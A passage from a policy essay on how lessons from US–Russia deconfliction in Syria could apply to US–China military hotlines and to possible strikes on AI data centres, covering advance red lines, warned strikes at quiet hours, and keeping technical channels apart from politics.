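Announcing an attack over any of these lines could also make it less useful for reassurance. Milley's call in 2020 was useful because he could say that no attack was coming. If an American officer later used the same line to say that missiles were on their way to a Chinese city, Chinese officers would have good reason to dread the next call and less reason to believe a reassuring one.

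### What could still carry over

Some of the Syrian method does not depend on the country struck being another state's client. The Syrian strikes offer partial answers to questions that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists as unsolved, including how states could keep retaliation narrow and communicate it clearly, and which emergency channels they could build.

Governments can learn each other's red lines in advance, as Lavrov said the Americans did before the April 2018 strike. China and the United States could tell each other that they would treat an attack on any computer system used to control nuclear weapons as the start of a nuclear war. They would not have to say where those systems were, but an attacker would then need good intelligence to avoid them. There is also a risk that a government would put its AI project in the same building as a system it had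 declared off limits.

An attacker can also strike when few people are around. A data centre needs far fewer people at night than an air base does. In a client state or a third country with weak air defences, the attacker could phone the operator an hour ahead, tell everyone to get out and still destroy nearly all the hardware, because the operator couldn't move the racks in time. A warning would not make the attack lawful or welcome, but the government may find it easier to stay calm if no one has died. Choosing a quiet hour without giving a warning is less reliable. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on a Sunday in 1981, expecting the foreign workers to be away, but killed a French technician.

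The third thing worth copying is the separation of technical contact from politics. The line in Syria outlasted several political crises, partly because soldiers ran it and mostly kept to practical matters. The new American and Chinese channels are much more closely tied to politics. The September statement announced the AI channel and the military memorandum alongside tariff cuts and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It could do that, but officials may lose a channel that came out of a friendly summit if a later summit goes badly.

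To make the channel more reliable, the two militaries could staff it around the clock with officers who know each other and who call every day about routine matters. They could also agree that an urgent message goes to whoever picks up, as the Americans decided after the delay at Deir ez-Zor. The memorandum they have promised to sign might help too, by giving each side a way to show anger without cutting off calls. China showed its anger in 2023 by not answering the phone, whereas Russia, when it needed to show anger in April 2017, had a document it could suspend while its officers kept taking calls.
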